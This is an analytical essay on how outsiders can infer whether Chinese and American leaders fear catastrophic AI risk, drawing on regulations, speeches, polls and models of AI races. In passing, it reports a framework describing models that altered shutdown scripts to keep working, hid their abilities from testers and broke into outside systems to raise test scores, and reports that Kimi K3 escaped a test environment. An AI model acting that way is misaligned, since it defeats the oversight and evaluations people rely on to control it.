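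Companies also influenced the rules. The next regulation, signed in November 2022, covers deepfakes, but regulators adopted the blander term "deep synthesis", which Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had promoted.

The couriers' case suggests that public opinion can influence a government even without competitive elections. The regulation's provisions on couriers' rest breaks are therefore weak evidence of Xi's own beliefs. The demand that platforms "actively transmit positive energy" is better evidence of what the leadership wanted, since control of public discussion is a long-standing party aim.

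### How the generative AI rule became softer

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. The draft required training data and generated content to be "true and accurate". Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet this requirement, because they make things up. If a model produced forbidden content, its provider would have had three months to retrain it so that it didn't do so again. The draft also set fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

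The final version came out in July and took effect on 15 August. Providers now had to take effective measures to make data and answers more accurate, which a company can do without making them fully accurate. The final version also dropped the three-month deadline and the specific fines, and it no longer applied to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

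China published no record of who asked for each change, but there are some clues. On 28 April, between the draft and the final text, the Politburo called for attention to developing general AI and to preventing its risks. The regulator had issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final measures, including the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Neither of these two had signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis, and both had reason to worry about holding back a new industry. Companies also had an interest in weaker duties.

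Sheehan later linked the relaxation to fear of falling behind in AI, a weak economy and competition with other powers, according to the abstract of a talk he gave at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. That fits the timing and explains why the government as a whole wanted a softer rule, but it doesn't explain which official won the argument. The leadership probably influenced this text more than the earlier ones. It seems to have wanted growth, with enough control over content to be politically safe.

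Neither version is evidence of concern about catastrophe. The rules prohibit a chatbot from contradicting the official account of Tiananmen Square but do not cover a laboratory that trains a dangerous model for its own use. China's algorithm registry has a similar gap, because developers must register algorithms based on their ability to influence public opinion or mobilise people, not their ability to help someone build a weapon. The registry does give officials model-checking experience that they could apply to catastrophic risk.

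Sheehan also noted in 2023 that the internet regulator might lose its leading position as AI policy moved beyond online content, its speciality. An agency in that position has a reason to take up new dangers whether or not its officials worry about them, though it may also take them up because they are real.

### What binds developers in December 2026

China's rules on catastrophic risk are still almost entirely guidance. Its binding AI rules mostly deal with content, personal rights or social harm. A newer regulation limits AI companions but encourages the business in principle, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The Cybersecurity Law now has a clause on AI, but the clause places no new binding duties on developers, according to the same newsletter.

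| Measure | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, in force 2022 | Binding | Online content, with some rights for users and workers |
| Deep synthesis, in force 2023 | Binding | Deepfakes, false news and political content |
| Generative AI, in force 2023 | Binding | Content, training data and users' rights |
| AI companions | Binding | Protection of minors and other users |
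| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Statute, but no new duties for developers | General support for AI development and governance |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Sorting and handling AI security incidents |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Keeping agents under users' control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Nearly every AI risk, including catastrophe |

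The guidelines on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, come closest to practical rules on loss of control. According to The Straits Times, they tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Any company would want much of this from software that can spend its money. The emergency guidelines of 2025 do not explicitly mention risks from the most advanced models, though officials could use their reporting channels in a catastrophe.

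TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes much further in describing the danger. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, prepared the framework under the internet regulator's guidance. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction may exceed what humans can predict and control. A box describes models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into real outside systems to raise a test score. The framework also calls for research into shared norms for handling catastrophic risks.

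Yet the same framework makes promoting innovation the "first priority". It also lists as a safety risk that "certain countries" use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. That clause could reflect either fear of AI or anger at Washington.

The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told Chinese state television that the framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a ruler for measuring companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Voluntary guidance can therefore still matter in China, because a company that ignores it may have trouble with its regulator later. But that depends on regulators using the framework, which sets no penalty for releasing a dangerous model.

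Other commitments are voluntary. AI Safety in China reported that seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments by early 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework that calls for tests of extreme-risk abilities before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* treats this as common ground with the United States.

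A national AI law could change this. The legislature included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Scholars have published their own drafts, and one from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create an AI regulator and require licences for high-risk AI work. Those drafts show what experts want, but a rival could learn almost nothing from them about what Xi believes.

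### What top leaders have said

The rules reveal so little about the leaders that their own statements matter more, even though speeches are weak evidence. A technical committee used the term "loss of control" nearly two years before Xi used it in a public speech. The first version of the committee's framework, in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle.

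In January 2026, nine months after calling for emergency planning on AI, Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo study session on future technologies. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that his speech in Shanghai that July was the first time he is known to have applied it to AI specifically.

The January remark is slightly better evidence of belief than the July one, because its immediate audience was officials rather than foreign guests. But outsiders see only summaries of Politburo study sessions, and the party chooses what goes into them.

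In the Shanghai speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi 2026), Xi first discussed openness and innovation, calling AI a "rare, historic opportunity". He then turned to safety, calling for laws, monitoring and emergency systems, and measures to "forestall loss of control". In the same passage he asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American chip controls. Much of the rest concerned help for developing countries and the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had set up in Shanghai.

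Some of the wording in Xi's speech probably came from lower levels of government. Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, categories that TC260 had already used in the second version of its framework. Two months after the speech, the third version repeated Xi's call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response nearly word for word. The speech and the new framework are therefore not independent signs of alarm.

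Two other senior leaders have warned international business audiences about AI. Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned at Davos in January 2025 against unrestrained competition in AI. Premier Li Qiang, the committee's second-ranking member, said in June 2026 that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports.

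In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay for domestic readers in the internet regulator's magazine. It is useful evidence because a security minister would probably be involved if China ever had to decide whether to slow AI development. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen worried about political rumours, cyberattacks, foreign spies, data leaks and the use of AI in war. He wanted specific AI laws and a platform to monitor risks, but also more research into chips and basic software. The China Daily account does not mention machines escaping human control. The threats it describes come mostly from other people, and some of Chen's remedies would help China compete.

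The talks with the United States have produced agreements but revealed little about motives. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that after the September summit in Washington, the Chinese foreign ministry released a one-page statement with few details. The statement included the channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI planned for November. Bessent later said in a television interview, covered by AsiaOne, that both leaders wanted humans involved in military AI decisions. Even if his account is precise, it is an American's description of what Xi agreed to, and a promise about weapons doesn't cover a company training a stronger model.

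### Growing concern, or useful language

The argument that China's senior leaders are growing more concerned rests mainly on how their remarks about AI have changed. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes in the DigiChina forum that safety used to come at the end of those remarks, if it came up at all. In July 2026 Xi gave it a prominent place, a few days after discussing it at length at a national science conference. Lu's explanation is that Chinese officials saw dangers from the most powerful models as remote while Chinese models lagged behind, but found that view harder to hold once Chinese models approached the frontier. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a British government test environment, which made the problem a domestic one for China.

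Some of the experts who promote these ideas to leaders also seem sincere. After Britain's 2023 summit, scientists and scholars with foreign connections set up the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper on the association, they "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risk. In Kingdon's terms, they were policy entrepreneurs, who adapted a foreign idea to make it acceptable in Chinese politics. The same paper describes safety as a lower priority than economic growth.

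Sceptics can point out that the language also serves other purposes well. "Controllability" has been a slogan in Chinese AI policy for years, and Arcesati notes that it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, used "human control" broadly, to include preserving human judgement. Talk of shared danger also supports China's bid to lead global AI governance, particularly among countries that resent American dominance.

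Beijing rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, even as it warned of AI's threat to political, economic and social stability, Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. This is evidence against the cynical explanation that Beijing talked about safety mainly to slow the American frontrunners down, because in that case it should have welcomed the call. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Beijing may have feared AI but still rejected a slowdown on those terms because it thought it would keep China behind for good.

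Chinese advisers may think the danger is real but distant. According to AI Safety in China, a safety report from a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very capable AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Sheehan and Singer (2025), writing about the second version of the framework, describe China as trying to improve safety at the frontier without heavy-handed regulation. One would expect binding rules on content, cautious guidance on catastrophe and steady support for industry from a government that thought the danger real but distant, but one would expect much the same from a government that found the subject useful in diplomacy.

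Evidence could separate these explanations only if it showed the party giving up something it wants, such as the influence it might gain from open models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that the popularity of these models gives Beijing a chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Beijing would give up part of that chance if it adopted a binding rule that stopped developers from releasing dangerous models openly. But Arcesati warns that limits on foreign access might come from fear of leaking know-how. Analysts would therefore need to see whether the rule also kept the models from Chinese users, which fear of leaks to foreigners would not explain.

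### Less noise and less to see

Competitive elections make it harder to infer what leaders believe from what they say and do, and China doesn't have them. An American governor who signs an AI law three years before a presidential election might be trying to win votes in it, whereas Xi isn't trying to win an election when he mentions loss of control. Analysts can therefore set aside one large source of error for speeches and rules that clearly come from Xi personally.

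It is hard to know which rules those are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader personally decides on a third of Chinese AI rules. In those cases, 60% of concerned leaders and 10% of unconcerned ones approve the rule, as in the earlier example with little pressure. In the rest, the leader approves 90% of what ministries propose without much thought, whether concerned or not. Overall, 80% of concerned leaders and about 63% of unconcerned ones adopt a given rule. Starting from a 30% chance that the leader is concerned, adoption raises the estimate to 35%. Someone who assumed that every rule was the leader's own choice would estimate 72%.

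Outsiders have more evidence on this problem in the United States. Reporters found out who had phoned Trump on the morning he cancelled his AI order, and anyone can compare the versions of Lori Trahan's bill. Some of the accounts insiders give reporters are self-serving, but their rivals can contradict them in public. No comparable account exists of how seven Chinese agencies settled the generative AI measures. Sheehan's method recovers a surprising amount from drafts, signatures and state media, but mostly about the middle of the system. It can show that Tencent changed a word, but not what Xi would have done if the ministries had brought him a licensing law.

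Inaction may be easier to interpret in China than in the United States, because Xi faces far fewer obstacles than an American president who needs a law from Congress. In 2021 the Chinese leadership shut down most of the country's for-profit school tutoring industry within months, despite the money and jobs at stake. If Xi believed that a Chinese AI laboratory might soon cause mass death, he could probably impose compulsory tests just as quickly. Two years after the first framework described the danger, no published national rule requires such tests. This is moderate evidence against urgent fear among top leaders. It is weaker evidence against a longer-term worry, since Chinese regulators often begin with standards and make them binding later. They can also give companies private instructions that foreigners never hear about.

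The planned AI law will be a better test than the framework if outsiders can see enough of the drafting. They could then check whether provisions on catastrophic risk pass from the scholars' drafts into an official draft and then into the final text. If a licensing clause disappears, they will know that somebody objected, but perhaps not whether it was Moonshot, the planning agency or Xi.

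## From the rule to conduct in a race

Even if analysts knew exactly what Xi or Trump believed about catastrophic risk, they would have to work out what either man would do in a race. A frightened leader may hurry and an unworried one may hold back, as with the two hypothetical prime ministers.

### Racing out of fear

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if the country's own laboratories build the most powerful AI first, and a 20% chance if a rival's do. (These numbers are invented.) New evidence then convinces the leader that both risks are twice as high, at 20% and 40%. The leader is now more frightened, but also has more reason to hurry, because winning the race would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points instead of 10.

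*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, little changes after a limited AI disaster, the kind of "warning shot" that many people hope would frighten governments into cooperating. Coming second is still almost worthless, so each side keeps racing. The disaster can even speed up the race if each side expects AI to turn out better in its own hands. To slow the race, the disaster would have to be bad enough for governments to change what the winner stands to gain or lose, for instance by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

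The frightened leader's reasoning is weak because hurrying makes an accident more likely. If rushing raised the chance of catastrophe in the leader's own laboratories from 20% to 45%, it would be safer to let the rival finish first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a broader version of this objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who want the United States to race towards superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions imply the race is extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy.

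A leader could accept all of this and still race if they thought the rival would race whatever they did. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how that can happen among AI laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger that its speed creates. With illustrative numbers, three racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend it to 69. A laboratory that holds back alone doesn't slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. In Gan's model, each laboratory races harder when there are more competitors. A separate model, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, also finds that strong competition can make the race riskier.

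These models are about companies, and the 18 and 69 months are not forecasts. But a worried head of government without an agreement faces a similar choice.

Frightened people have also wrongly believed they were in a race. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Two decades later, the analyst Daniel Ellsberg worked on American nuclear strategy, believing that the Soviet Union was rushing ahead in long-range missiles. But according to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against its own Manhattan Project in 1942 and the Soviet Union decided against a missile build-up in 1958. Both American efforts mainly sped up dangerous developments on one side. Einstein and Ellsberg each called his involvement the greatest mistake of his life.

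That judgement relies heavily on hindsight, since nobody in Washington could have known in 1939 what Germany would decide three years later. Still, it gives a government that isn't racing a practical reason to let others verify that, because a frightened rival that can't tell will probably assume it is racing.

### Warnings that rivals don't trust

Concern may also fail to produce restraint because developers don't act on evidence of danger, or don't believe the evidence other developers show them. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing AI laboratories, each with a private system that warns it of approaching danger. Each laboratory must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

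One of the model's two main results is a "hysteresis trap", named after the tendency of some systems to stay in one state after conditions have changed. Because the laboratories are afraid of losing their position in the race, they wait for too high a level of risk before they act. For example, a laboratory that would stop at a 10% risk if it were alone might wait for 40% when it has a competitor. A convincing warning of a 25% risk would then not stop either laboratory, even if both received it.

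The other result is that a rival will discount everything a laboratory shares if it suspects the laboratory of showing only its most alarming evidence. A laboratory may do this to make its rival take a danger seriously.

Bayes' rule illustrates how much suspicion can matter, again with invented numbers. A laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models will be uncontrollable. Its competitor then announces a test showing that they will be. If such tests come out positive 90% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, the announcement raises the chance to 67%. But if the laboratory thinks its competitor would announce a danger half the time even if there were none, just to slow the laboratory down, the chance rises only to 17%.

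Governments have the same problem with each other's warnings. The Global Times, for example, called Anthropic's appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War" tactic. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. If so, Chinese officials should find American warnings easier to believe as Chinese models catch up. But whoever is furthest ahead is likely to see a new danger first, when rivals are least able to check it.

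Secrecy about AI systems makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing firms whose internal AI systems become visible, profitable and risky only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its competitor responds, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. Gan finds that when every laboratory immediately publishes what it learns about capabilities, none can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. No government is likely to order such openness, but a leader who could see inside the rival's laboratories would have less reason to race out of fear.

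### Adding constraint to the forecast

Leaders who want to change their country's foreign policy often can't. In his first term, Trump wanted to remove sanctions on Russia, but Congress didn't allow it (Mattes 2023, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*). A South African court ruled that the government couldn't leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. Rodrigo Duterte came to power in the Philippines promising to move away from the United States and closer to China, but this largely didn't happen, partly because the U.S. alliance was so ingrained in the bureaucracy. Foreign governments that looked only at what these leaders wanted would have predicted the wrong policy.

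A forecast of restraint in an AI race should therefore include the chance that something other than the leader's own judgement will force it. Call that chance q. It covers laws, courts, voters and coalition partners. When none of them forces restraint, the leader decides. Suppose that concerned leaders then hold back half the time and other leaders a tenth of the time. If c is the chance that the leader is concerned, the forecast is

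$$P(\text{restraint}) = q + (1-q)\,\bigl[0.5\,c + 0.1\,(1-c)\bigr]$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. The values for c come from the earlier calculation, where the probability that a leader was concerned was 36% if they adopted the rule under strong pressure and 72% if they adopted it under little pressure.

| | Chance that the leader is concerned (c) | Chance that constraint forces restraint (q) | Forecast of restraint |
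|---|---|---|---|
| Rule driven by pressure | 36% | 0.4 | 55% |
| Order driven by the leader | 72% | 0.1 | 45% |
| Rule driven by pressure, after the pressure weakens | 36% | 0.1 | 32% |

The popular rule is much weaker evidence of what the leader believes, yet the state that adopted it is more likely to hold back as long as the pressure lasts. If the pressure fades and q falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the forecast chance of restraint drops from 55% to 32%. The forecasts for the two rules are equal when q is about 0.27.

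The result also depends on how concerned leaders behave when they are free to choose. If they held back about 73% of the time instead of half, the rules in the first two rows would predict equal restraint. If fear made concerned leaders race, so that they held back only 5% of the time, evidence of concern would slightly lower the forecast of restraint.

A popular rule has a high q only if it limits development in some way. A company could comply fully with California's SB 53, for example, and still train models as fast as it liked. Even under the SAFE AI Act, q would depend partly on whether the Commerce Secretary was worried enough to use its power to slow development. A law may also bind companies but not a secret government project.

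### Whether the public would still want restraint

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly when pollsters don't ask what they would give up. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The question didn't mention China. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States.

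Voters seem to support strict AI rules even when pollsters mention China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling company Change Research conducted in April 2026. Most preferred stricter rules even if that might mean losing the lead in AI to China. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The company had found a similar result in March 2025, when it asked about rules that would make American firms less competitive globally.

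In that earlier survey, though, a majority also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China's progress. A politician who insists that voters must choose between stricter rules and the lead can pull those who want both in either direction. It is also easier to accept that America might lose its lead than to watch it happen. And the survey asked about stricter rules, which many people may picture as tests and labels rather than as an American laboratory stopping work for a year while a Chinese one continues.

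News of a Chinese lead may not shock the public. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 36% of Americans already believed China was more advanced in AI. Only 12% believed the United States was, and a third weren't sure. So when most Americans told AP-NORC in September that AI was moving too fast, many of them probably thought their country was behind China or level with it.

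Other results suggest that a president could win support for racing. Pew Research Center found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The age gap was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30 holding this view. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping their edge over China. But it notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores in 2025, so people who say they care about the competition don't necessarily act on it.

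Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. If leaders followed these priorities, the pressure for restraint would last. But respondents rated each goal separately, and a race would force the government to trade one against the other.

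Public fear of AI may not lead to demands for restraint in military uses, the part of the race that governments care about most. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw more risk in AI were more willing to support these uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Some may have thought that if AI is dangerous, their own army should have it, though the survey doesn't establish this.

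Evidence about the Chinese public is thinner. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The question didn't mention a rival or specify a kind of regulation. Chinese opinion can affect policy, as the couriers' case showed, but Xi could ignore it in a crisis more easily than an American president could ignore American opinion.

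To better test whether pressure would last, pollsters could tell a random half of respondents that the rival had just pulled ahead, then ask everyone about a specific pause. The difference between the two halves' answers would give a rough idea of how far q might fall.

### Companies and security officials

The leaders of several American AI companies are adding to the pressure for restraint by calling for a slowdown, as Ortutay and Sanders note, but they might stop calling for one during a race.

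Gan's model suggests why a company might change sides. Every laboratory would benefit from a common rule, but a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind and hardly reduces the danger. An American law is a common rule only for the companies it covers. As long as those companies mainly worry about each other, they can all support it. If a Chinese company became their strongest competitor, the same law would look like unilateral restraint, and they would have a good commercial reason to ask for exemptions. Analysts could look for early signs in lobbying, such as a company that still supports the law in public but asks for a clause suspending it if a foreign developer takes the lead.

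Companies won't always follow their government, either. CSET notes that private firms lead much of AI development, and that their motives may differ from those of the state where they are based. A company that was losing money or feared an accident might keep asking for a slowdown after its government had decided to race. But it couldn't do much about a project the government ran itself.

Scholars cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) say that China has already loosened its rules because of the race argument. One of them, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, describes Chinese regulation as strategically lenient and thinks this leniency may give Chinese AI firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The article adds that a Chinese position paper on AI governance endorses responsible development but warns against any framework that might contain the country's progress.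 A rival's lead would therefore probably strengthen the Chinese officials who already want weaker rules.

Security officials could weaken domestic constraint even more than companies could. Leaders of democracies usually have a freer hand in national security than in areas such as monetary policy, as Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) point out in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*. If a president moved the decision about pausing AI from a civilian regulator to the National Security Council, fewer people would know about it or be able to object. Some laws make this easy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

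Such a move lowers q and makes the leader's beliefs matter more. A ten-point rise in the chance that the leader is concerned adds about 2.4 points to the forecast of restraint when q is 0.4, but four points when q is zero. An analyst who had paid little attention to a president's private views because Congress seemed to be in charge would have to return to them as soon as the security officials took over.

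Domestic constraints can survive a sudden shock. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, announced a historic turning point and promised weapons for Ukraine and a larger defence budget. Mattes notes that the change was slower and less complete than it first appeared, and that by the autumn of 2023 the government had retreated from its promise to spend 2% of national income on defence every year. A country that learned of a rival's AI breakthrough might also take longer to start racing than its leader's first speech suggested.

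### When the leader changes

A race could easily outlast a presidency. The best general evidence on how a change of leader affects foreign policy comes from *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022), which covers leadership changes from 1919 to 2018 in every country with more than 500,000 people. It examines whether new leaders change foreign policy when they rely on different groups in society from their predecessors, and whether democracies change less than other states.

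They measured policy on military alliances, votes in the United Nations General Assembly, economic sanctions, and trade. Mattes explains that they wanted policies that differ in how much they divide society, how far a leader can control them alone, and how tightly international law binds them. For example, a government can change its UN votes without asking anyone, while an alliance may need the legislature's approval.

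New leaders with different supporters brought more change in all four areas, although for sanctions the pattern appeared only when Leeds and Mattes left out the United States, whose sanctions policy is very stable. Democracies were at least as consistent as other states in alliances, UN votes and sanctions, and often more so. Leeds and Mattes offer two reasons for this consistency. Democratic leaders need the support of a large part of the population, so one leader's supporters overlap with the next one's. Legislatures, courts and officials can also obstruct a leader who wants a sharp break.

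Trade was the exception. Both democracies and other states were more likely to change their trade policy when a leader with different supporters took over. Trade policy creates obvious winners and losers at home, and people care about it.

AI rules probably resemble trade in this respect. They affect identifiable companies, workers and towns, and the two American parties disagree about some of their purposes. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, but the two groups differed more on competing with other countries. A rival might reasonably expect a new American president from the other party to keep talking about human control but change how much of its lead the country would risk for it.

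The legal form of a rule also affects whether it lasts. Trump complained about NATO throughout his first term but never left it, partly because Congress voted overwhelmingly to support the alliance. He did leave the Paris climate accord and the Iran nuclear deal, neither of which the Senate had approved as a treaty. His AI order of June 2026 is closer to those two, since he or any successor could revoke it alone.

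Suppose, in the earlier example, that analysts know nothing about a new leader, so the chance that the leader is concerned returns to 30%. If the constraints stay the same, the forecast falls only from 55% to 53% for the state with the popular rule, but from 45% to 30% for the state with the leader's order. If the new leader revokes that order and nothing else forces restraint, the forecast for that state falls to 22%.

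These findings are a limited guide to an AI race, because none of the four policies involved giving up a technology while a rival pursued it. Mattes also worries that polarisation could make democracies less steady in future, because leaders no longer compete for voters in the middle and may want to undo whatever the other side did. Leeds explains in Rice University's *New Rice book* that other countries will cooperate only if they believe the relationship will survive the next election.

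Foreign observers may not notice when a change of leader should make them reassess a country. Renshon and colleagues tested this with two experiments on Americans recruited online. In the first, 1,804 people read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries. The researchers randomly varied whether the text said that one country had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether it had the same leader then, and whether its leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. Participants then estimated whether the country would stand firm this time.

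In the first experiment, participants put the chance that a country would stand firm at 80% on average if it had stood firm before, compared with 35% if it had backed down. Past behaviour still made a difference of about 35 percentage points when a different leader had been in charge. Having the same leader added another 24 points when that leader controlled foreign policy, and 16 when the leader had very little control. In the second experiment, which used a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran, the extra effect of having the same leader was smaller but again grew with the leader's influence, from 5 points to 11.

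Participants attached separate reputations to the country and its leader, and gave the leader's more weight when the leader had more power. But they still gave considerable weight to the reputation of a leader who supposedly controlled almost nothing. The participants weren't diplomats, and the experiments concerned willingness to fight, not restraint. Renshon and colleagues expect officials to distinguish more carefully between leaders and countries, but they didn't test any officials.

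If domestic choices also shape a leader's reputation abroad, as Goldfien and colleagues argue, observers could make the same mistakes about AI rules. Chinese analysts might treat an American president's order as a national commitment and be surprised when the next president drops it. Or they might credit a president with a statute Congress would have passed anyway, and wrongly expect it to disappear when the president leaves.

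### What an analyst should report

If a report simply calls a foreign government "serious about AI safety," readers can't tell which part of the forecast the evidence supports. Analysts should separately estimate what the leader believes, how likely domestic constraints are to force restraint, and what the state would do in a race.

Estimating belief and constraint separately also shows analysts where more information would help. Suppose they put the chance that a leader is concerned between 30% and 45%, and q between 0.1 and 0.4. Varying the belief estimate across its range, with q fixed at 0.25, changes the forecast of restraint by less than five points, while varying q across its range, with belief fixed at 36%, changes it by 23 points. In that case, analysts should probably spend less time on the leader's speeches and more on whether the courts would enforce the rule against the government.

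Intelligence agencies keep such estimates up to date with a method called Indications and Warning. Analysts decide in advance which observable events would suggest that a threat is growing, then watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes using this method to monitor the danger of AI systems escaping human control. The method would also suit tracking a rival's AI policy, because analysts who choose the events beforehand can't so easily explain away the ones they dislike.

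| Estimate | Events that would raise it | Events that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is concerned | The leader keeps a costly safety measure after supporters ask to drop it, or orders precautions in secret | The leader abandons precautions as soon as they stop being popular |
| Constraint would force restraint | A court stops a government AI project, or the opposition promises to keep the law | The legislature adds a national security exemption, or the largest companies ask to suspend the law |
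| The state would hold back in a race | It delays a powerful model while a rival is close behind, and lets outsiders check | It secretly adds computing power during an agreed pause |

Some events affect more than one estimate. If a worried leader loses an election, analysts must estimate the successor's beliefs afresh, but a statute may survive. If a leader declares an emergency and takes over a regulator's powers, the leader is less constrained, but may have done it to stop a dangerous project. CSET suggests including costly signals in talks with rivals and in tabletop exercises, in which officials act out a crisis. Such exercises could reveal analysts' unexamined assumptions about another country's officials.

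Analysts need two estimates of conduct in a race, one for when their own country holds back and one for when it doesn't. In the invented example, concerned leaders held back half the time. Suppose they did so 70% of the time when their rival held back and 30% when it raced. The chance that the state with the leader's order holds back is then 58% if its rival does and 32% if it doesn't. For the state with the popular rule, the figures are 59% and 50%, because the law forces some restraint whatever the rival does. But if a racing rival also weakened the pressure behind that law, so that q fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the 50% would drop to 25%. Analysts therefore need two estimates of the constraint as well.
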